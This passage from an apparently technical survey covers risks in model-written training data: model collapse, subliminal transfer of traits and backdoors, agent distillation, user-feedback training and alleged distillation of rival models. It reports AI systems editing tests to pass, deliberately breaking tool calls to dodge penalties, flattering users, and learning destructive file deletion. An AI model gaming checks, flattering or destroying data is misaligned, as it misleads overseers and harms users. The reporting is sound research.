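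Developers can check their own data more thoroughly, but their methods can still miss leaks. *Towards On-Policy Data Evolution for Visual-Native Multimodal Deep Search Agents* (2026) describes one of the more careful checks. The team blocked benchmark websites while collecting data, then compared its training sets with 2,586 test questions and 2,371 images. It found no leaks, and all 51 suspicious images were false alarms. But its search for similar questions relied on shared wording, so it could have missed paraphrases.

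## Experiments on faults passed on through model-written data

Text written by a model may cover less variety than the text the model learned from, or pass on one of the model's habits without mentioning it. Searches for leaked test questions can't find these faults because they are spread across a whole collection of data. Researchers have studied them by training one model on another's output and measuring what changes.

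### Model collapse in a worked example

Suppose a statistician draws 100 numbers from a bell curve and fits a new curve to them, using their mean and their variance (the average squared distance from that mean). The statistician then draws 100 numbers from the fitted curve, fits another curve, and repeats. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the mean of the curve it came from, so each fitted variance is on average 99% of the previous one. After 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99^100, or 37% of the original. A few runs with much higher variance raise that average, and a typical run ends at about 13%. The centre of the curve also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

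Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance removes the average shrinkage. But *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still goes to zero eventually. Rare events disappear first. An event with a 1% chance is missing from 100 samples 37% of the time, and a model that only reproduces what it has seen can't bring it back.

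If the statistician instead keeps the old numbers, adds 100 new ones each round and fits the whole pool, the expected variance shrinks by a fraction 1/(100k²) in round k. That is 1% in the first round, 0.25% in the second and 0.11% in the third, and the losses over all rounds add up to a small finite total.

| Numbers used in each round | Expected variance after 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
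| 100 from the latest curve | 37% | 0% |
| 100k from the latest curve in round k | 95% | 0%, but extremely slowly |
| The original 100 and all later ones | 98% | 98% |

### Replacing and accumulating data

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect of replacing real text with model-written text. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. Each generation of the model continued every passage in the training set, and the next generation was trained on those continuations. Prediction error on real text rose over the generations, but only slightly when each generation also received a random 10% of the original text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth generation wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations, so variety probably fell faster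 than with ordinary sampling.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pretrained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. When each generation of model-written stories replaced the previous stories, the error rose, and one eighth-generation story contains the phrase "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the new stories were added to the originals instead, the error stayed level or fell. Replacing the data with ever-larger sets of new model-written stories still made the models worse, though more slowly, so keeping the originals helped by more than making the dataset larger. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those originals, so the protection came from keeping a fixed starting set and didn't require human-written text.

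Accumulating data doesn't prevent all harm. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image models still got slowly worse and stopped drawing details such as glasses on faces. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on a growing pool of synthetic data can avoid collapse and still do worse than one trained on the real data alone.

### Mixing web text with model-written text

A developer is more likely to add some model-written text to web text than to replace all of it. To find out how much to add, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model either rephrased web pages or wrote new textbook chapters from keywords and outlines. The team measured prediction error on a varied set of English texts.

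| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No clear gain |
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Same error 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of data |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | Worse |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text settled at about 30%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced better training text than a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one.

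The web text in this comparison was unfiltered. Rewriting a messy page in clear English partly cleans it, so the speed-up might be smaller against the carefully filtered text that developers use. The experiment also covered only one round of training on model output, so it can't show what happens when later models rewrite the rewritten text.

Published mixtures have similar proportions. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, NVIDIA researcher Tramel (2026) says that 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC (30%) are synthetic, as is about 40% of the data for Microsoft's Phi-4. Tramel also cites a Kimi K2 result that training once on each of ten different rephrasings worked at least as well as training ten times on one. Tramel describes synthetic data as a multiplier on real data and not yet a replacement for it. Kang and colleagues' results support that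 view, since rephrased text helped only when mixed with ordinary web text, and every rephrased page started as a web page.

### Whether developers' practice leads to collapse

Collapse appears when model output replaces earlier data over many rounds and nothing outside the model corrects the output. Pretraining mostly avoids these conditions because developers keep old web text and filter what they add. The growing machine-written share of the web is a bigger concern for recent subjects because there is no older human writing about them.

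Fine-tuning comes closer to the conditions for collapse, because models write most of the examples and a developer may train each new model on its predecessor's answers. Zhipu observed that models trained only on model-written answers drift towards verbose, formulaic prose, which looks like a mild case of collapse. Agent traces are partly protected, because programs and websites supply part of each record and a verifier usually rejects failed runs.

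### What a verifier can and can't correct

A verifier brings in information from outside the generating model, including its own mistakes. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse a model that generates data, keeps what a verifier accepts, retrains on it and repeats. In their simplified setting, each round moves the model closer to what the verifier would consider correct. Ignoring sampling noise, the movement is roughly

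distance from the verifier's answer after k rounds = ρᵏ × starting distance

where ρ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's answer is 11, the model starts at 8 and ρ is 0.5. The model's estimates are then 8, 9.5, 10.25, 10.63 and 10.81. The error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds, then rises towards 1. A stricter verifier gets the model to 11 sooner but doesn't change where it ends up.

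Yi and colleagues saw the early gains and the levelling off in practice. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a verifier found most realistic. On a measure where lower is better, it reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. But the verifier had learned from those 60,000 digits, so the method still depended on the real data. Weaker verifiers gave smaller gains or made the generator worse. In a test on news summaries, the verifier compared each summary with a human-written one. Filtering improved a small language model for several rounds, while retraining without filtering left its performance about the same.

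In on-policy distillation, the teacher model acts as the verifier and can reward faulty answers. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment with Qwen models in which the student occasionally wrote faulty, repetitive answers. The teacher gave these answers high scores, so training made them common. Leaving these answers out of the training loss let the student recover, and a warm-up stage before distillation prevented the problem.

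### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They gave a teacher a standing instruction saying that it loved a certain animal, then had it write 30,000 continuations of random number lists. They removed anything that wasn't a correctly formatted list of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. They trained a control student on lists the model wrote without the instruction.

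Students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B named the teacher's favourite more often for most animals, but less often for elephants, dogs and tigers. The effect was stronger for politicians. One student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The students in the politician tests also refused to name a favourite less often than the original model, which refused 20% to 25% of the time. Google's Gemma showed a smaller effect and Mistral's Ministral almost none. Reading the lists would not have revealed the problem, since a simple classifier could barely tell the numbers from the teacher that favoured pandas apart from the control's.

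A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let d be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how a model's outputs on some text respond to each parameter. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is proportional to JᵀJd. The component of that step along d is proportional to |Jd|², which is never negative. So training on any text, even random numbers, can't initially move the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it closer. The argument fails if the two models start with different parameters, because the same change d would then affect their outputs differently.

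Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much a teacher model and a student model need to have in common for a trait to pass between them. The teachers were small Pythia models, each given a favourite animal. They trained many students on number lists the teachers wrote, then counted how often a student gave its teacher's animal a higher probability than every control student did.

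| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pretraining data, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between unrelated models is therefore possible but usually weak, and it may also depend on the training method. In Nief, Fu and colleagues' *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect depended on the size of the LoRA adapter (a small set of added parameters trained in place of the full model) and disappeared when the whole model was trained. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the prompt used in training, and in 12.9% without it. Tang and colleagues did get transfer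 when training a whole model, but it had only 160 million parameters, so it remains unclear whether this would happen in large models.

Traits that matter more than a favourite animal can also be passed on this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that abilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger) transferred, and that the effect was stronger for abilities the student already had. One possible remedy is to mask the few tokens on which teachers with different traits would disagree. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier research found that this removed most of the transfer.

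### Distilling a developer's own checkpoints

A developer that merges its own specialist models usually starts the teachers and the student from the same base model, the condition under which faults transfer most strongly. *DeepSeek-V4* and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describe merges of this kind. Developers have good reason to use related models, because a student that already writes like its teacher learns from it more easily.

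In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. They then used each model as a teacher and distilled it into a copy of the original model on harmless prompts. The student picked up some of the harmful behaviour even in on-policy distillation, where it wrote all the text itself. It picked up more this way than through ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. Tang and colleagues also found transfer in on-policy distillation, and a few hundred distinct texts gave about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

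Inspecting the training text offers little protection here, because the fault is in the teacher's scores. A coding specialist that learned to cheat during RL might pass on that habit while teaching something else, so a developer would do better to test each specialist's behaviour before merging it. Askin and colleagues also used the same mechanism to restore good behaviour in a student, by distilling from a well-behaved teacher. In all these experiments, researchers planted the trait deliberately, and faults that arise by accident in a specialist may be weaker.

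### Shortcuts and unsafe habits in agent training

Filtering works best when the fault is visible in individual records. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini solve arithmetic puzzles where it could either find the answer or edit the test. They kept the 15,599 attempts that passed. In about 190 of these (1.2%), the model had cheated, for instance by making the test always return "True".

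Student models fine-tuned on this data hardly ever cheated at first. After RL, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96% of its attempts, although the same RL without the fine-tuning had not taught it to cheat. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated in either case. The Qwen model also cheated more on ordinary programming problems, where the share of cheats among solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 3% to 38%. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero throughout RL and the model honestly solved about 78% of the puzzles. But this filter needed an independent check of the arithmetic, because a developer relying on the tests alone would have kept every cheating attempt.

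Benchmark scores may not reveal faults passed on through model-written data. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), an agent trained on unfiltered traces scored 43.0% on spreadsheet tasks, compared with 44.0% for one trained only on traces that passed a verifier.

Some habits can pass from one model to another through training data that shows no obvious sign of them. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama agent to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for safe tasks such as reading files. They removed every plan that contained a word like "delete" or "purge" and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest. They then tested that copy on ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete things or take a reversible step.

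| Agent | Runs in which it destroyed something |
|---|---|
| Original model | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random tasks | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained to prefer reversible steps | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 33.9% |

An AI auditor added to the word filter removed only one of 1,200 plans, and the student's preference for deletion did not fall. The filter may have contributed to the problem, because it removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, so the teacher's habit influenced which tasks remained. However, the filter kept most of the larger models' plans, and those models still passed on the habit. Results varied widely between training runs. In a simpler test with a single decision, three students chose a destructive action first in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of cases. The students mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to delete anything.

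Removing visible cheating may also fail when a related model wrote the data. Askin and colleagues cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in a production training pipeline, where removing the cheating runs did not remove the misaligned behaviour that followed. Khalifa and colleagues used a teacher model from a different company than their student models, so its traits were less likely to pass to the students through the remaining examples.

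Inoculation prompting is an alternative to filtering. It adds an instruction to cheat during training and removes it afterwards, so that the model associates cheating with the instruction. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic has reported using inoculation prompting on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but that the method only partly prevents cheating in RL. In Khalifa and colleagues' test, it reduced cheating but harmed honest problem-solving more than filtering did.

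### Refusals and mistaken identity

*Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models gave the wrong name for their developer, most often OpenAI. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) describes a version of Alibaba's Qwen-Max that, when given prompts designed to confuse it, refused to play a role and then called itself Claude. The paper concludes that the model had absorbed Claude's safety training.

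Claude's answers may well have been in the training data, but they could have come from either web pages or deliberate distillation. Models also mistake themselves for others in their own family. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists a case in which GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3. A wrong name is therefore weak evidence of where a model's training data came from, and even weaker evidence of whether the model inherited more serious faults.

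## User feedback in deployed products as preference data

Users of a deployed product continually react to the model's output, and the developer can record those reactions without hiring anyone. Unlike a teacher model's text, these reactions provide information from outside the model about tasks people actually needed done. The feedback can be explicit, such as a click on a thumbs-up button, or implicit, where the developer infers an opinion from the user's behaviour.

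| Reaction | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether an answer pleased someone who chose to click | Those who click may differ from those who don't, and people can reward flattery |
| Choice between two answers | Which answer the user preferred | The user may judge by length or tone |
| Accepting suggested code | Whether the code looked right at first sight | Short, obvious suggestions are easy to accept |
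| Keeping or editing the code | Whether the code stayed in the project | Bad code stays if nobody checks it, and good code goes if plans change |
| Complaining in the next message | Whether the user noticed a problem | Users who put up with a fault look satisfied |
| Abandoning the session | Whether the user wanted to continue | Someone who has finished looks the same as someone who has given up |

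Only the choice between two answers gives a preference pair directly. For the other reactions, the developer needs a rule that turns behaviour into a score. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open system for code suggestions that records a rejection if the user doesn't press the Tab key within 10 seconds. A programmer who is still reading a long suggestion after 10 seconds is recorded as rejecting it.

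The choice of measure also affects what the model learns to write. GitHub originally optimised its coding assistant, Copilot, for acceptance rate, which, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, could favour many short, simple suggestions. Suppose users accept 60% of one-line suggestions and 30% of ten-line ones. The short suggestions have twice the acceptance rate, but the long ones produce five times as much accepted code (an average of 3 lines per suggestion instead of 0.6). GitHub now also counts the characters that users accept and keep.

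### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then began withdrawing it four days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains these updates with SFT and then RL, combining several reward signals with different weights in the RL stage. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the use of memory and included newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

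An invented example shows how adding a signal can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

honest: 1.0 − 0.6w

flattering: 0.7 + 0.2w

The honest answer scores higher when w is below 0.375. Above that, RL makes the flattering answer more likely, even though neither signal has changed.

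OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of users' positive reactions.

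The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to win approval in training would also score well in the test. This resembles reward overoptimisation, except that the imperfect measure came from real people instead of a reward model. The expert testers came closer to finding the problem because they judged the behaviour itself.

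After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behavioural faults even when A/B results look good, and to giving expert testers' impressions more weight. It kept using user feedback, but said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

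OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of the same update with and without users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings probably contributed to the flattery, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

### Training on accepted and rejected code

Cursor's code editor includes Tab, a model that predicts the programmer's next edit and may show it as a suggestion. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

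0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other parts of the code. Because this kind of RL needs user reactions to the current version of the model, Cursor releases a new version and collects the next batch of data within about two hours.

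The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same number of requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. If they had previously accepted 25 out of 100, they would now accept about 25 out of 79, and the number of rejected suggestions would fall from 75 to about 54. Tab had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful to programmers but isn't evidence that the model wrote better code.

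Feedback on this scale contains far more information than paid labelling usually provides. Suppose Tab shows a suggestion for one request in ten and users accept a quarter of them. That gives 40 million outcomes a day, each containing at most 0.81 bit, for a total of about 4 megabytes. A million preference labels at 75% accuracy contain about 24 kilobytes. But 4 megabytes of plain text is only about a million tokens, and the outcomes mostly concern which small edits to show, so they can't replace the code from which the model learned to write those edits.

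Cursor has also applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a simulated environment can copy a computer quite closely, but not the person instructing the agent. Each training cycle therefore uses billions of tokens from real interactions and takes about five hours, including tests for unexpected declines in ability.

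In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delay fell by 10.3%. The test had a control group, which makes it better evidence than a comparison of successive releases. But Cursor reports no margins of error, and the measures resemble the reactions that training rewarded. Cursor also didn't compare training on user feedback with the same amount of extra RL in simulated environments, so the test can't show which is the better source of data.

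Composer found two shortcuts during this training:

- Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls. On tasks it was likely to fail, Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose and so avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.
- Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward.

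In both cases, the model gained more by avoiding judgement than by improving its work. This can happen whenever a developer treats missing feedback as neutral.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done. The argument is more convincing for code than for personal advice. A programmer will often notice when a program doesn't run, but someone who receives flattering advice, as some GPT-4o users did, may never learn that it was bad.

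### Public voting sites

On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site ranks the models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. Each vote that isn't a tie is also a preference pair for a developer who has the prompt and both answers. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos reports more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations.

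The voters are volunteers whose interests differ from those of the general public. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues note that a published sample of 33,000 Arena conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. They also examined about 197,000 prompts that the site had sent to Cohere's models and found that an average of 20% were duplicates or near-duplicates. Scale AI launched a rival site in September 2025 with unpaid voters from more than 100 countries. The rival site ranks models separately by region, profession and age group, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

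Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, mainly studied which developers benefit from the votes. They estimated that developers of closed models had received 61.4% of Arena's data, including 20.4% for OpenAI and 19.2% for Google. Open-weight models had received 29.7%, and models with fully open code and data 8.9%. The shares differed partly because Arena showed some developers' models much more often and let developers test unreleased versions privately. Meta tested 27 such versions before releasing Llama 4. Developers that hosted their own models could also collect every prompt those models received, while others could often request only 20% of the data on their models.

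To measure the effect of Arena data, the team fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps, with different shares of Arena data. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
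| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning on Arena data made the model much better at the kind of prompt Arena users write, but did not improve its general knowledge. This is one of the few controlled tests of data from a public product. Because the model was fine-tuned on conversations, the test measures their value and not that of the votes alone.

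Arena fairly objected that an AI judge had scored ArenaHard, so the test doesn't establish that a model would gain as much with human voters. Arena also disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave its own, 40.9%. But the study's figures for open-weight and fully open models add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

They also disagreed about how much a developer gains by testing many versions and publishing only the best. In the study's simulations, the gain was 50 to 100 points. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests, shrinking as new votes arrive. It also said any developer may test several versions.

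Arena has since changed some rules but kept the arrangement that gives frequent testers more data. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several unreleased versions privately, and Arena shares conversation data to help them improve their models. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* committed the site to publishing all votes behind the public ranking from July 2025, but only some of the prompts and answers. Outsiders can recompute the ranking from the votes alone, but they need the text to train a reward model.

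Developers optimise for these voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version it submitted was customised for human preference.

### What consumer terms allow

Barrett (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that companies train most major chatbots on consumers' conversations by default. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI, and explains how users can opt out. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* also cover coding agents.

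| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Personal chats | May train on them unless the user opts out | May train on them if the user's setting allows it |
| Coding agents | The same for Codex, with a separate setting for full environments | The same for Claude Code on Free, Pro and Max accounts |
| Temporary or incognito chats | No training | No training to improve Claude |
| Thumbs ratings | May train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
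| Business products and API | No training unless the organisation opts in | No training by default, but may train on conversations that users send as feedback |

Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users had turned this on. Under the terms it adopted that year, it may train on them unless users turn this off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Existing users had to choose a setting by October 8, 2025, to keep using Claude (Anthropic, 2025). If they agree, Anthropic keeps the data for five years. The latest policy changes, effective July 8, 2026, left that choice in place (Anthropic, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*).

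Under these terms, developers can't by default train on most of what companies do through business accounts, so professional work may be underrepresented in the data. Anthropic also excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless someone copies it into the conversation, so an agent session can lack some of the tool responses that a full trace would contain.

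## Reported distillation of competitors' models

Developers' terms of use also commonly forbid customers from training competing models on a model's answers. In 2026, Anthropic and three US agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. The accusers have a stake in the matter, since Anthropic competes with these developers and cites the campaigns in support of US controls on chip exports, and the agencies represent one side in a rivalry between governments. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, treats Anthropic's counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

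### Anthropic's two accounts

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), published in September, named more developers and reported much larger counts.

| Developer | Exchanges, February account | Exchanges, September report | Abilities sought |
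|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | 151 million, May to July | Agent tasks, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | Agentic coding, tool use |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Reasoning, grading against rubrics |
| Zhipu | None reported | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | Reasoning, cybersecurity |
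| Xiaomi | None reported | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | Coding sessions, conversations |

The September counts cover very different lengths of time. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day over three months, and DeepSeek about 860,000 a day over two weeks. Adding up counts from successive accusations can also count the same exchanges twice, because the periods can overlap. According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), Anthropic told US lawmakers in June that operators linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. The September count for Alibaba covers most of that period.

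Reports of distillation repeatedly mention agentic coding and tool use, the abilities that developers find hardest to get from web text. But many of the exchanges produced something other than agent runs for a model to imitate. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which yields AI preference data. Zhipu used most of about 3 million exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Xiaomi had Claude reconstruct the software environments behind its own users' coding sessions.

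According to Anthropic and the US agencies, the developers mostly gained access through resellers and accounts opened under false identities.

### What request logs can show

Anthropic can see the requests, the answers and account details, but not how a competitor trains its models. Thousands of nearly identical requests for written-out reasoning are hard to explain except as data collection. Large numbers of ordinary coding requests are more ambiguous, because a company testing a rival's model or reselling access to it would send them too. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers, so some of the exchanges served customers, whether or not they were also used for training.

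Anthropic says the timing of MiniMax's requests matched MiniMax's public product plans, and that the company moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. It also says the Chinese company SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. If so, SenseTime's own instructions would have passed through Claude, which is close to direct evidence of training.

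Anthropic states that Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into supervised fine-tuning examples and used them for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic doesn't explain how it identified those versions. It may have learned this from Alibaba's other requests to Claude, since it says Alibaba also used Claude to build its training infrastructure.

Even proof that a developer trained a model on copied data would not show how much the model improved. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the data. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A Chinese news article, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), reports that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%.

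The difference is 43 of the 500 tasks, so training on full reasoning evidently works much better than training on a summary. But the article gives no score for the student before distillation, so it's impossible to tell how much of either result came from Claude.

### What the counts amount to in tokens

Lambert's essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, in the newsletter Interconnects, converts the February exchange counts into tokens. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, since Olmo 3's SFT data had about 20 billion tokens.

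However, much of the text in an agent's exchanges is repeated, because an agent normally sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If a run has 24 rounds and each adds 1,000 tokens, the exchanges contain 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 24,000 = 300,000 tokens in total, an average of 12,500 each, which is within Lambert's range. The finished trace has only 24,000 tokens.

The choice between these two ways of counting makes a large difference to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges:

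| Tokens counted per exchange | Total | Share of DeepSeek's 33 trillion pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (new text only, as in the example) | 151 billion | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 1.5 trillion | 5% |
| 25,000 | 3.8 trillion | 11% |

Even the lowest figure is nearly four times the size of NVIDIA's collection of agent traces for midtraining. Copied exchanges could therefore plausibly make up much of a developer's fine-tuning data, but they could hardly replace its web text. The developer would also discard many of the exchanges as failed, duplicated or irrelevant.

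Lambert judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. The September count for DeepSeek was about 80 times as large, so the effect may no longer be negligible.

### The joint advisory

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory on DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (known internationally as Z.AI). The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. They say the companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

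The agencies infer that distillation is "core" from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That inference is weak because it doesn't compare the campaigns with the rest of the developers' work. The Chinese developers' technical reports describe pretraining on tens of trillions of tokens, along with hundreds of thousands of runnable coding tasks and extensive RL. The developers have a stake in these accounts too, but billions of tokens of copied text would be a small addition to such a program, however valuable each token was. The claim is more plausible if it refers only to the examples that teach a model to reason and use tools.

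The advisory's timeline also conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies list 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, too late to have contributed to the original R1 or V3 and after the period the agencies give. At most three of the 12, all older GPT models, were available before R1's release.

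DeepSeek released updated versions of both models during 2025, and the list may combine several of them. Later versions of V3 could have used GPT-5's output. The mistake doesn't rule out copying by DeepSeek. According to Just Security, OpenAI separately told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. But the mistake does make the advisory's other details less reliable, such as the claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies may also have relied on the American companies' own findings, so agreement between the advisory and Anthropic's report shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

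### Replies and other explanations

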